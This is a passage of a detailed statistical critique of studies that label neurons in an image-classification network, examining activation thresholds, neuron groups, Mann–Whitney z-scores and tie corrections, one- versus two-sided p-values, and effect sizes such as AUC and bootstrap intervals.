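Crosswalk pictures activate neuron 1 about three times as often as non-target pictures do, and about twice as strongly when they activate it. For neuron 43, the activation rates are close and the two groups of pictures differ mostly in how strongly they activate it, so comparing only how often the activation is above zero leaves out most of the evidence for its label.

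Neuron 18 shows the opposite. Slope pictures activate it more often than other pictures do, but the non-target pictures that activate it produce slightly stronger responses. A strong response is therefore not a sign of a slope in particular. The mean and median don't show this, since both are higher for slopes.

### Raising the threshold

In the error-margin study, Dalal and colleagues measured the non-target rate at four thresholds: above zero, and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. They took the three best-ranked labels for each neuron and kept those with a target rate over 80%. They then repeated the measurement on the 1,050 re-annotated ADE20K images.

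| Label and neuron | Non-target images | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| central_reservation, 43 | Google | 84.97% | 57.99% | 19.73% | 2.91% |
| central_reservation, 43 | ADE20K | 44.89% | 34.34% | 14.93% | 3.82% |
| cross_walk, 1 | Google | 28.24% | 6.80% | 1.52% | 0.52% |
| cross_walk, 1 | ADE20K | 21.47% | 16.39% | 9.78% | 2.92% |
| buffet, 62 | Google | 32.71% | 12.37% | 3.71% | 0.83% |
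| buffet, 62 | ADE20K | 40.14% | 25.82% | 9.47% | 1.80% |

A higher threshold removes most non-target firings. Neuron 43 responds to nearly everything in the Google pool, but seldom strongly.

A higher threshold also removes target firings, but the study reports target rates only for activations above zero. For neuron 1, the 2023 figures give a rough idea of the loss. Forty percent of its maximum activation is 4.36, which is higher than the median of 4.13 for the held-back crosswalk pictures, so at most 23 of the 47 pictures can exceed that threshold.

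Thresholds based on the maximum activation also depend on the image collection, because the maximum comes from a single image and tends to be higher in a larger collection. Two teams could therefore apply "40% of the maximum" to the same neuron and get different thresholds. A percentile of the activations on a fixed set of images would be more stable.

### Groups of neurons

Dalal and colleagues also tried to reduce firing on non-target images by combining neurons with related labels. A group fires on an image only if every neuron in it exceeds the threshold. Because 64 neurons form about 2^64 groups, testing them all is infeasible, so they tested only groups of neurons that share a concept. More neurons shared "skyscraper" than any other concept.

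| Neurons | Target rate above 0 | Non-target rate above 0 | Non-target rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% |

The group of three activates on almost all the skyscraper images and on far fewer other images than any of its members does alone. Adding neuron 26, whose own label "skyscraper, river" had failed, lowers the target rate by another 15 percentage points.

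The three neurons tend to fire on the same non-target pictures. If they fired independently, all three would fire together on about 20% of these pictures (0.549 × 0.704 × 0.516), but they do so on 29%. Above the 20% threshold, the rate would be 1.2% if they were independent, but it is 3.0%. The neurons probably share some triggers other than skyscrapers, which limits how much using them as a group can help.

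### Whether the Google rates carry over

Dalal and colleagues treat the Google rates as upper limits, which they call error margins, and predicted that the ADE20K rates would be similar or lower. With 33 labels and four thresholds, they had 132 comparisons to test. For each they ran a Mann–Whitney test, a comparison of ranks, with the alternative hypothesis that the Google rate is higher. They counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference.)

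By this standard, 72 of the 132 comparisons were significant: 13 above zero, 15 above 20%, 21 above 40% and 23 above 60%. But in 21 of these, the ADE20K rate was higher than the Google rate, the opposite of what the test was supposed to show.

One case suggests that the tests did not compare rates. For the group of four skyscraper neurons at the 60% threshold, the Google rate is zero and the ADE20K rate is 0.116%, or one image out of 864. The reported p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶, which a difference of one image cannot produce. The tests may have compared activation values instead, in which case they do not support a claim about rates.

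Dalal and colleagues then ran a signed-rank test at each threshold, using only the comparisons that were already significant. They report a significant drop from Google to ADE20K at every threshold. However, their full table gives a p-value of 0.058 at 60%, which the shortened table lists as below 0.05.

For activations above zero, the ADE20K rate is lower than the Google rate for 28 of the 33 labels. It is also lower for 28 labels at the 20% threshold, but for only 18 at 40% and 15 at 60%. The Google rates are therefore usually valid upper limits on the ADE20K rates at the two lower thresholds, but are too low for about half the labels at the two higher ones.

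"Cross_walk" is among the worst cases. At the 40% threshold, its non-target rate rises from 1.5% on Google pictures to 9.8% on ADE20K images. This may be because the Google pictures, which are largely of household objects, are an easier test than ADE20K, which has many streets. Crosswalks that the annotators missed could also explain part of the rise.

### How often a detection is wrong

Neuron 62 activated above its 20% threshold for 12.374% of non-buffet pictures. In both the error-margin study and the journal article, Dalal and colleagues mistook this share for the chance that a "buffet" detection is wrong.

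Bayes' theorem gives the actual chance. Let T be the target rate and N the non-target rate at the chosen threshold, and let b be the share of all images that show the concept. Then

share of detections that are wrong = N(1 − b) / [N(1 − b) + T × b].

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show a buffet and that all 50 activate the neuron above the threshold. About 118 of the other 950 (12.374%) do too, so 118 of the 168 detections (70%) are wrong. In fact, only 83.6% of buffet images activated the neuron at all. At that rate, 74% of detections would be wrong.

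The next table gives the lowest possible share of wrong detections, with every buffet image above the threshold.

| Images that show a buffet | Wrong detections, Google rate (12.4%) | Wrong detections, ADE20K rate (25.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 96% |
| 5% | 70% | 83% |
| 20% | 33% | 51% |
| 50% | 11% | 21% |

Given the Google rate, the 12.374% figure would be correct only if about 47% of all images showed a buffet and every buffet image exceeded the threshold.

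The study's own ADE20K images contradict it more directly. The published percentages for "buffet" fit only one number of non-buffet images up to 1,050, which is 887, so at most 163 of the 1,050 images can show a buffet. That is still a lot, perhaps because "buffet" can also mean a sideboard. Among the 887 non-buffet images, 229 exceeded the 20% threshold. Even if all 163 buffet images did too, 229 of the 392 detections (58%) would be wrong.

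For a fixed b, the share of wrong detections depends only on the ratio of T to N. A higher threshold therefore reduces that share only if it lowers the non-target rate by a larger proportion than the target rate. For neuron 1 and the Google pictures, the ratio is about 3 with a threshold of zero. With a threshold of 40% of the maximum, it could be as high as 32, because at most 49% of crosswalk pictures and only 1.5% of the others exceed that level.

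Most of this advantage may disappear on ADE20K. If crosswalks there activate the neuron as the Google ones do, the ratio is about 4.3 above zero and at most 5 above the 40% threshold. ADE20K crosswalks could well activate it more strongly, since the network trained on images from that collection, but the study does not report their target rates.

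## The Mann–Whitney test and its z-score

The Mann–Whitney U test compares target and non-target images without a threshold or an average. It sorts all the images by activation and tests whether the target images rank higher than they would in a random split. Because only the order matters, a very large activation counts no more than one just above the rest. Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published the test in 1947. Frank Wilcoxon had described an equivalent test in 1945, so it is also known as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test.

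### The null hypothesis

Let F be the distribution of a neuron's activations over target images and G the distribution over non-target images. The null hypothesis is F = G, which means that for every value x, the chance of an activation at or below x is the same for both kinds of image. Under this hypothesis, the two distributions have the same spread and share of zeros, as well as the same average.

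If F = G, the activations don't depend on which images are targets. If the images are also independent of each other, every way of dividing the pooled activations into two groups of the given sizes is equally likely. The test measures how unusual the actual division is among these.

The Kansas State papers word the null hypothesis loosely. Dalal and colleagues (2023) state it as activation values being "not different", which is close enough, but they then describe the test as a comparison of activation percentages. The test uses no threshold, so it does not compare percentages. In their first SUN2012 study, Sen Sarma and colleagues state the null hypothesis as "no significant difference" between the activations. A null hypothesis is a claim about the distributions the sample came from, so it should not mention significance, which is a property of the sample.

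### Counting pairs

Suppose four target images give activations of 0, 2.6, 3.3 and 4.1, and six non-target images give 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.9. The Mann–Whitney test compares every target with every non-target, which makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Its statistic, U, is the sum of the pairs' scores, where a pair scores 1 if the target is higher, ½ if the two are equal and 0 if the non-target is higher.

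| Target activation | Non-targets below it | Non-targets equal to it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2.6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

So U = 18.5. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the AUC, the probability that a random target image activates the neuron more than a random non-target image, with ties counting half. Here the AUC is 18.5/24, or 0.77.

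Ranks give the same U with less work when there are many images. Rank all ten activations from lowest to highest and give tied values their average rank. The four zeros share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5. The target ranks are then 2.5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 28.5. With n1 target images and R1 as the sum of their ranks,

U = R1 − n1(n1 + 1)/2 = 28.5 − 10 = 18.5.

### From U to z

Under the null hypothesis a target is as likely to win a pair as to lose it, so with n2 non-target images the expected value of U is

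mean of U = n1 × n2 / 2,

which is 12 in the example. Without ties, the standard deviation is

SD of U = √[n1 × n2 × (n1 + n2 + 1) / 12],

or √22 = 4.69. The variance of 22 is much larger than the 6 that 24 independent coin tosses would give. The pairs are not independent, because an image with a very high activation wins all its comparisons at once.

The z-score is the distance of U from its mean in standard deviations:

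z = (U − mean of U) / SD of U = (18.5 − 12) / 4.69 = 1.39.

Ties reduce the standard deviation, because swapping two images with the same activation leaves U unchanged. If t is the number of images that share a value, and N = n1 + n2, the corrected formula is

SD of U = √{(n1 × n2 / 12) × [(N + 1) − Σ(t³ − t) / (N(N − 1))]},

where the sum runs over all the groups of tied values. The example has one such group, the four zeros, so t³ − t = 60 and the sum divided by N(N − 1) is 60/90, or 0.67. The standard deviation falls to 4.55 and z rises to 1.43.

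The correction is small here but can be large for a neuron with many zero activations. If a share s of all the images has zero activation and there are no other ties, the correction multiplies the standard deviation by roughly √(1 − s³). This increases z by about 1% with 30% zeros and by 23% with 70%, and nearly doubles it with 90%. Leaving out the correction therefore understates the evidence, especially for neurons that seldom fire.

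SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, applies the tie correction. By default it also moves U half a point towards the mean, because U changes in steps while the normal curve is smooth. This continuity correction lowers z in the example from 1.43 to 1.32. With dozens of target images and hundreds of others, the correction makes almost no difference.

### Exact and permutation tests

Researchers turn z into a p-value by treating it as a draw from a standard normal distribution. This works well for large samples, but for small ones it is better to compute the null distribution of U directly.

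Without ties, that distribution depends only on n1 and n2, and Mann and Whitney's original paper gave a recursive formula for it, as *Optimal design of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney-test* (2022) notes. With ties the formula no longer holds, but a permutation test does the same job:

1. Put the activations of both groups into one pool.
2. Divide the pool at random into groups of the original sizes and calculate U.
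3. Repeat this for every possible division, or for many random ones.
4. The p-value is the share of divisions with a U at least as extreme as the real one.

There are 210 ways to choose four images out of ten. In the example, 19 of them give a U of 18.5 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 19/210, or 0.090. The tie-corrected normal approximation gives 0.076 without the continuity correction and 0.093 with it.

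Checking every division soon becomes impossible as the groups grow. An example in *Mann-Whitneyの U 検定*, a Japanese tutorial, has 4,457,400 divisions, which a computer can still check. For 47 crosswalk pictures and 666 others, there are more than 10⁷². The usual solution is to draw B random divisions, count the k that are at least as extreme as the real one, and report (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 9,999 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001, so a claim of p < 0.00001 needs at least 100,000 draws.

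A permutation test is worth running when either group has fewer than about ten images, when all but a few activations are zero, or when the p-value is close to the cut-off. Software may not choose the right method automatically. According to a Japanese guide to *scipy.stats*, the library's automatic setting uses the exact method only when one group is very small (about eight values) and there are no ties. Otherwise it uses the normal approximation, even with six target images if the pool is full of zeros. Selecting "exact" in that case gives a wrong null distribution, because the exact method doesn't account for ties. The user has to request the permutation test separately.

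### Why a rejection does not establish different medians

A Mann–Whitney result indicates a shift in the median only if the two distributions have the same shape, as *Instability and Information* (2015) points out. This assumption usually fails for neurons, because only the non-target activations cluster at zero. Textbooks still often present the test as a comparison of medians, and *Foundations of Descriptive and Inferential Statistics* (2013), a set of lecture notes, gives equal medians as the null hypothesis.

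The test can favour the group with the lower median, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) warns. Suppose 60 of 100 target images give an activation of 1 and the other 40 give 3, while 49 of 100 non-target images give 0 and the other 51 give 2. The target median is 1 and the non-target median is 2. But the target image has the higher activation in 69% of the pairs of one target and one non-target image, and the tie-corrected z is 4.9 in favour of the targets.

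The test responds to the share of pairs that the targets win. If F and G differ but each group wins half the pairs, the test does not systematically detect the difference. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) shows this by simulating two groups of 1,000 values 10,000 times. Both groups came from normal distributions centred on zero, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 3, and the AUC averaged 0.500. The paper concludes that the real null hypothesis is AUC = 0.5, not F = G.

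However, the standard z-score does not test that hypothesis properly either. In the simulation, the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.0155, but the formula for z, which assumes F = G, gives 0.0129. A two-sided test at the 5% level would therefore reject about 10% of the time, even though neither group tends to be higher.

The error can be worse when the groups differ greatly in size, as they do in neuron studies. For example, a study might have 1,260 non-target images with almost identical activations and 20 target images with activations scattered widely on both sides of them. The test then rejects whenever 13 or more of the 20 targets fall on the same side, which happens by chance about 26% of the time. If instead the target activations are almost identical and the non-target activations are scattered, the test almost never rejects. These extreme cases don't cast doubt on a result as clear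 as neuron 1's, but they matter for labels that barely pass.

### The sign of z

In the worked example, z was positive because U counted the pairs that the targets won. Counting the pairs that the non-targets won gives U = 24 − 18.5 = 5.5 and z = −1.39. Both conventions are common, so readers can't interpret the sign of z without knowing which group's wins U counts.

Most of the Kansas State tables use the second version, where a negative z means that non-target activations tend to be lower, as a correct label predicts. But in their 2024 follow-up, Dalal and colleagues report negative z-scores for the labels from concept induction and GPT-4 and positive ones, from 4.52 to 8.70, for the eight CLIP-Dissect labels. The target rates, means and medians are higher than the non-target ones for those eight labels too, so the sign must have flipped. A reader who took only negative z-scores as support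 would wrongly reject all eight.

### One-sided and two-sided p-values

A one-sided p-value is the chance, under the null hypothesis, of a z at least as far from zero in the predicted direction as the observed one. A two-sided p-value also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, so it is twice as large. The one-sided version is valid if the researcher fixed the direction before seeing the data. A neuron label fixes the direction, since "crosswalk" would be a poor label if crosswalks lowered the neuron's activation.

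The papers rarely state which version they used, but a reader can often work it out from z. The last three columns of the next table are calculated from the published z-scores and activation rates.

| Study, neuron and label | Published z | Published p | One-sided | Two-sided | Two-sided with tie correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, neuron 49, footboard, chain | −2.58 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0086 |
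| 2023, neuron 18, slope | −2.03 | 0.0209 | 0.0212 | 0.0424 | 0.0396 |
| 2024, neuron 14, Living Room (GPT-4) | −0.77 | 0.4413 | 0.2206 | 0.4413 | 0.43 |
| SUN2012, first study, neuron 7, snow, mountain | −3.04 | 0.00061 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 |
| SUN2012, second study, neuron 41, skyscraper | −1.40 | 0.15536 | 0.0808 | 0.1615 | 0.1559 |
| SUN2012, second study, neuron 62, wardrobe and telephone | −2.98 | 0.00193 | 0.0014 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 |

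The 2023 p-values are one-sided. The 2024 paper reprints them beside two-sided values for the GPT-4 labels, so the p-values in its tables are not directly comparable.

The SUN2012 rows are harder to explain. For neuron 41 in the study of real and generated images by Sen Sarma and colleagues, the published p-value is 0.15536, which matches neither the one-sided 0.0808 nor the two-sided 0.1615. Rounding of z cannot explain the difference, but the tie correction can. The published rates fit 20 target images, 4 of which gave zero, and 1,260 non-target images, 379 of which gave zero. With 383 zeros among 1,280 images, the corrected z is −1.42 and the two-sided p-value is 0.156.

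The same calculation reproduces, within rounding, all 22 p-values that the two SUN2012 studies report as exact numbers. The researchers seem to have taken two-sided, tie-corrected p-values from a statistics program and calculated the z-scores separately with the plain textbook formula. Neither paper describes the calculation, so this is an inference, but another procedure seems unlikely to match so many values.

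None of the verdicts at the 5% level depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. "Slope", the weakest label to pass in 2023, would also pass a two-sided test. But the SUN2012 studies set a stricter standard than the 2023 study. They require both p < 0.05 and a negative z, and with two-sided p-values, only 2.5% of useless labels would meet both conditions by chance.

In the 2024 study, GPT-4 labels neuron 31 "Urban Street Scene". Dalal and colleagues count this label as a failure because the table gives a p-value of 0.164 for its z of −2.4. The two-sided p-value for −2.4 is 0.0164, so the table is probably missing a zero and the label should have passed.

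An older version of SciPy returned half the two-sided p-value for this test unless the user chose an alternative hypothesis. That number equals the one-sided p-value if the difference goes in the predicted direction. If the non-target activations are higher, the returned p-value is just as small, so a label that the data contradict appears to pass. Checking the sign of z, or whether the AUC is above 0.5, catches the mistake.

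### The 2023 results

For neuron 1 and "cross_walk", Dalal and colleagues report z = −8.92 and p < 0.00001. The normal curve puts the chance of a z this low at about 2 in 10¹⁹, but that figure is not worth quoting, because the approximation is unreliable so far into the tail and because duplicate or related pictures would matter far more than such tiny differences in p. The result rules out ordinary sampling luck as the reason crosswalk pictures scored higher than the rest of the pool.

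The only one of the 20 tests to fail was neuron 0 with the label "building" (z = −1.28, p = 0.0995). This does not show that buildings have no effect on the neuron. Its second-ranked label, "building, dome", had 63 target images, compared with 42 for "building", and passed with z = −2.83 and a one-sided p-value of 0.0023. The neuron may well respond slightly more strongly to some kinds of building.

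| Result | Neurons (z) |
|---|---|
| Not rejected | 0 (−1.28) |
| Rejected, z between −2 and −3 | 18 (−2.03), 49 (−2.58) |
| Rejected, z between −3 and −5 | 36 (−3.59), 19 (−4.00), 30 (−4.28) |
| Rejected, z between −5 and −7 | 29 (−5.92), 43 (−5.94), 51 (−6.03), 56 (−6.47), 16 (−6.72), 63 (−6.73), 3 (−6.84) |
| Rejected, z below −7 | 41 (−7.15), 57 (−7.55), 54 (−7.60), 22 (−7.74), 48 (−7.78), 8 (−8.30), 1 (−8.92) |

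The text of the 2023 paper mistakenly names neurons 16 and 49 as the two with significant but less overwhelming results. In the table, neuron 16 ("mountain, bushes") has a z of −6.72, and the weaker result belongs to neuron 18 ("slope"). An earlier passage correctly groups neurons 0, 18 and 49. The 2024 follow-up repeats the mistake.

Two p-values in the table are also too small. The paper lists p < 0.00001 for neurons 19 and 36, but their z-scores correspond to one-sided p-values of about 0.00003 and 0.00017, which are still low enough for both labels to pass easily.

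These z-scores do not include the tie correction. Neuron 41 activated for 25 of its 31 target pictures and about 15% of the others. Even if every non-target picture that activated it had ranked above every target picture that did, the corrected z would have had a magnitude of at least 7.5. The published value is −7.15, so it cannot include the correction. With the correction, neuron 1's z of −8.92 would become about −10.7.

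The appendix seems to follow a different rule. It tests "cross_walk" again as the neuron's second-ranked label, with what appear to be the same 47 target pictures but a different non-target pool, and reports z = −11.94. Without the correction this is impossible. If every target beats every non-target, the uncorrected z reaches

√[3 × n1 × n2 / (n1 + n2 + 1)],

which is always less than √(3 × n1). For 47 target pictures the limit is 11.87, however large the pool. The appendix must therefore have used the correction, or else the number is wrong. Either way, the rise from 8.92 to 11.94 is not evidence that the neuron responded more selectively in the second test.

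The appendix also reports tests of 14 second-ranked and 13 third-ranked labels that had passed the 80% screen. All 27 were significant, bringing the total, including the main table, to 46 of 47 tests. Some neurons keep the same label across the lists, so the tests are not all separate. The screen also made a high pass rate likely. Few of these neurons respond to 80% of the pictures in the pool, so the screen had already removed most of the labels that the test could have rejected.

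### Other tests for independent images

Dalal and colleagues chose the Mann–Whitney test because they saw no reason to expect activations to be normally distributed or to meet the conditions of the central limit theorem. They are clearly right about normality for a neuron whose activations are often zero, but their point about the theorem is doubtful. For independent images, the theorem needs only a finite variance, which activations have because pixel values are bounded. It is uncertain whether 21 to 53 target images are enough for the theorem to give a good approximation.

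The choice of test should depend mainly on which property of the activations matters. The next table shows the results of four tests on the ten activations from the worked example. With so few images, the p-values only illustrate how the tests differ.

| Test | What it compares | One-sided p in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mann–Whitney, by permutation | Order of the activations, assuming F = G | 0.09 |
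| Welch's t-test | Means | 0.07 |
| Median test | Shares above the overall median | 0.26 |
| Brunner–Munzel test | AUC against 0.5, allowing unequal spreads | 0.11 |

Welch's t-test divides the difference between the means by its standard error, which it estimates from the two groups separately:

t = (mean of targets − mean of non-targets) / √(s1²/n1 + s2²/n2),

where s1² and s2² are the two sample variances. It suits a question about average activation. The next layer of a network multiplies activations by weights and adds them up, so someone who studies a neuron's average contribution to that layer needs the mean, and a rank test would not supply it. The weakness of the t-test is its sensitivity to a few very high activations, especially with only 20 target images.

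The median test compares the share of images in each group whose activations exceed the median of all the images together. It ignores how far above or below the median an activation lies, so it is much less likely than the Mann–Whitney test to detect a real difference. When more than half of a neuron's activations across both groups are zero, the overall median is zero, and the test only compares how often each group's activations are above zero. A researcher can test that difference directly.

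Edgar Brunner and Ullrich Munzel's test takes AUC = 0.5 as its null hypothesis. It estimates the uncertainty of the AUC from the data, separately for each group, instead of using the standard deviation that follows from F = G. This makes it the best replacement when the target activations are much more or much less spread out than the others. It can also handle ties. In samples as small as the example's, it also needs a permutation version. Permuting the ordinary U does not solve the problem of unequal spreads, because shuffling assumes F = G.

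*The robusTest package* (2022) offers a related correction for testing whether the median of the differences between the groups is zero. The median of the differences is not the same as the difference between the medians. The paper shows that the ordinary Mann–Whitney test is not well calibrated for this hypothesis and adjusts the statistic so that the error rate is right in large samples. The derivation assumes continuous data, so it does not cover activations with a large share of exact zeros.

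The Mann–Whitney test with tie correction is a reasonable default for most neuron labels. If the Brunner–Munzel test gives a clearly different answer, the spreads of the target and non-target activations probably differ enough to affect the Mann–Whitney result, and the Brunner–Munzel result is more trustworthy.

### Paired images and the signed-rank test

For paired images, such as photographs and their edited copies, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the place of the tests above. It works in five steps:

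1. Subtract the counterpart's activation from the target's in each pair.
2. Drop the pairs with a difference of zero.
3. Rank the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
5. Compare the total with its expected value, m(m + 1)/4 for m remaining pairs.

The null hypothesis is that the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. Each ranked difference is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so m pairs have 2^m equally likely patterns of signs. With three pairs, if the activation drops in every pair, the one-sided p-value is 1/8, or 0.125. At least five pairs are needed for this p-value to fall below 0.05.

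Step 2 can discard much of the data. When Sen Sarma and colleagues compared the number of active neurons for photographs and for pictures generated from text, only 402 of the 793 pairs had different counts. The photograph had the higher count in 60% of those 402 pairs, with a p-value of about 3 in a million. Across all 793 pairs, the photograph had the higher count in about 30%, the generated picture had the higher count in about 20%, and the counts were equal in 49%.

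Sen Sarma and colleagues describe the null hypothesis as a median paired difference of zero. The median difference over all 793 pairs is zero, because nearly half the pairs are equal and the remaining differences fall on both sides of zero. The published median of 1 applies only to the 402 pairs that differ. The test still provides evidence that when pairs differ, the difference more often favours the real image.

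Dropping zeros also inflated some of the published averages. For pictures generated from text, the average number of strongly firing neurons fell by 0.75, but Sen Sarma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.81 to 2.16 for this drop. That interval fits only the 299 pairs with a non-zero difference, where the average drop is about 1.98.

The same thing would happen if edited photographs were used to test a neuron label. Suppose a neuron's activation is zero for both pictures in 90 of 100 pairs, and falls in nine of the other ten when the object is removed. The signed-rank test uses only those ten pairs and may well give a small p-value, although removing the object made no difference in 90% of the pairs. John Pratt's variant of the test ranks the zeros with the other differences before discarding them, which changes the weight of the other pairs but still doesn't account for how many pairs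 were equal. A report of the test should therefore give the number of equal pairs and the average difference over all pairs alongside the p-value.

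## Measuring how large the difference is

A z-score depends both on how strongly a neuron favours the target images and on how many images the researcher tested. In the 2023 results, "cross_walk" has a z of −8.92 and "road, car" only −6.03, yet the two labels separate target from non-target images about equally well. The z-scores differ because the test had 47 target images for the first label and 21 for the second. Comparing labels requires a measure that does not grow with the number of images.

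### AUC and the rank-biserial correlation

The AUC is the share of pairs that the target images win:

AUC = U / (n1 × n2).

It is 1 if every target is above every non-target, and 0.5 if neither group tends to be higher. Putting the AUC into the formula for z, without the tie correction, gives

z = (AUC − 0.5) × √[12 × n1 × n2 / (n1 + n2 + 1)].

The first factor is the effect, and the second depends only on the number of images. In the next table, the AUC stays at 0.55 and only the number of images changes.

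| Target images | Non-target images | z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 2.40 | 0.008 |
| 2,000 | 50,000 | 7.60 | below 0.00001 |

A neuron with an AUC of 0.55 would be nearly useless as a detector, but its z in the last row is as large as those of the best labels from 2023.

If the non-target pool is much larger than the target set, the second factor is close to √(12 × n1), and adding non-target images barely changes it. For neuron 1, with 47 targets and 666 non-targets, the factor is 22.9. An unlimited number of non-target images would raise it only to 23.7, while doubling the targets would raise it to 31.4.

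The rank-biserial correlation puts the AUC on a scale from −1 to 1:

rank-biserial correlation = 2 × AUC − 1.

The rank-biserial correlation for independent groups compares every target image with every non-target image. It is the share of these pairs in which the target image activates the neuron more, minus the share in which it activates the neuron less. Sen Sarma and colleagues used a different version for photographs and their generated counterparts. That version ranks the differences within each matched pair, so its values are not comparable with these.

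Neither measure reflects how far apart the activations are. A neuron has an AUC of 1 whether it gives 5.1 to every target and 5.0 to every other image, or 10 and 0. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so a label with an AUC of 0.95 can still be wrong for most of the images that make the neuron fire.

### The 2023 labels as effect sizes

Dalal and colleagues did not publish AUCs, but a reader can estimate them by solving the formula above for the AUC. Their table lists 713 total test pictures, so each label's non-target pool is 713 minus its own targets. The results are approximate because the published percentages do not fit that count exactly (28.94% of 666 is 192.7 pictures). However, the exact pool size matters little, since neuron 1's AUC would still be 0.89 with 627 non-target pictures instead of 666.

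| Neuron and label | Target pictures | Published z | AUC | Rank-biserial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, shower_stall, cistern | 35 | −8.30 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1, cross_walk | 47 | −8.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 51, road, car | 21 | −6.03 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 48, road | 42 | −7.78 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 43, central_reservation | 40 | −5.94 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 56, flusher, soap_dish | 53 | −6.47 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 30, teapot, saucepan | 27 | −4.28 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
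| 49, footboard, chain | 32 | −2.58 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 18, slope | 35 | −2.03 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0, building | 42 | −1.28 | 0.56 | 0.12 |

Ranking the labels by effect size gives a different order than ranking them by z-score. Neuron 1's label has the most extreme z-score of all 20, but neuron 8's has a larger effect. Neuron 56 has a more extreme z-score than neuron 51 but a much smaller AUC. "Slope" passed the test at p = 0.021, although a slope picture activates the neuron more strongly than a non-target picture in only about 60% of pairs.

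These estimates leave out the tie correction, as the published z-scores do. If neuron 1's z had included it, the AUC would be about 0.83 instead of 0.89.

### The same label against another pool

The AUC still depends on which non-target images the researcher chose. In their appendix, Dalal and colleagues retested some of the same labels, using images they had retrieved for second-ranked or third-ranked labels as the non-target images. The target images seem to be the same, since their number, activation rate, mean and median all match after correcting one appendix table in which the mean and median columns are swapped.

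| Neuron and label | z, main table | AUC | z, appendix | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cross_walk | −8.92 | 0.89 | −11.94 | 0.93 |
| 48, road | −7.78 | 0.86 | −8.91 | 0.91 |
| 18, slope | −2.03 | 0.60 | −2.89 | 0.64 |
| 54, skyscraper | −7.60 | 0.86 | −7.43 | 0.85 |

For neuron 1, the pool explains only part of the gap, because the appendix value seems to include the tie correction. The 0.93 in the table is based on that assumption.

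Neuron 48 seldom gives zero, so the tie correction would change its z by less than 1%, yet its AUC still rises by about 0.05. For "slope", the one-sided p-value falls from 0.021 to 0.002 even though the neuron, label and target pictures are the same. An AUC is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the pool.

### Mean activation difference

In CoSy, Kopf and colleagues report the AUC together with the mean activation difference, or MAD:

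MAD = (mean of targets − mean of controls) / standard deviation of controls.

The controls are the non-target images. A MAD of 2 means that the average target activation is two control standard deviations above the average control activation. Unlike the AUC, the MAD keeps rising as the target activations move further above the control activations. However, a few very high target activations can raise the target mean, and the formula ignores how much the target activations vary.

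The MAD becomes unstable when the control activations are nearly all zero. Suppose a neuron outputs either 0 or 5, and fires on 20% of target images and on 1 of 1,000 control images. The target mean is 1, the control mean is 0.005 and the control standard deviation is about 0.158, so the MAD is 6.3. Correct labels for output neurons have a similar MAD in one of CoSy's networks, but this neuron does not fire on 80% of the target images and has an AUC of only 0.60.

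The MAD in this example also depends almost entirely on the one control image that activated the neuron. If that activation had been 1 instead of 5, the MAD would be about 32. If it had been 0, the standard deviation would be zero and the MAD undefined. For neurons that seldom fire, the AUC and the two activation rates are more reliable.

CoSy's printed formula for AUC counts only pairs in which the target image has the strictly higher activation, so a tie scores 0 instead of ½, and a neuron that never fires gets an AUC of 0 instead of 0.5. By that formula, neuron 1's AUC would drop from 0.89 to 0.86, and neuron 41's, for which about 16% of pairs are ties at zero, would drop from 0.88 to 0.80. The results in CoSy probably changed little, because output neurons and averages over a feature map are seldom exactly zero.

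### A bootstrap interval for the AUC

An AUC from 20 or 40 target images is only an estimate. A bootstrap interval shows its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the images at hand:

1. Calculate the AUC from the n1 target and n2 non-target activations.
2. Draw n1 activations at random from the target list, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
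3. Draw n2 activations from the non-target list in the same way.
4. Calculate the AUC of the two new lists, counting ties as half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times.
6. Sort the results. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of a 95% interval.

The earlier example had target activations of 0, 2.6, 3.3 and 4.1, non-target activations of 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2 and 2.9, and an AUC of 0.77. One draw might give targets of 0, 2.6, 2.6 and 4.1 and non-targets of 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2, 2.9 and 2.9. The targets then score 1, 4, 4 and 6, for a total of 15 out of 24 pairs and an AUC of 0.63. Another draw might give an AUC of 0.9.

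Each new sample must draw from the target and non-target lists separately, because drawing from a combined list would simulate the null hypothesis, as a permutation test does. The interval is unreliable with very few images. It fails if the AUC is 1, because every new sample then also has an AUC of 1 and the interval has no width, even with only five targets.

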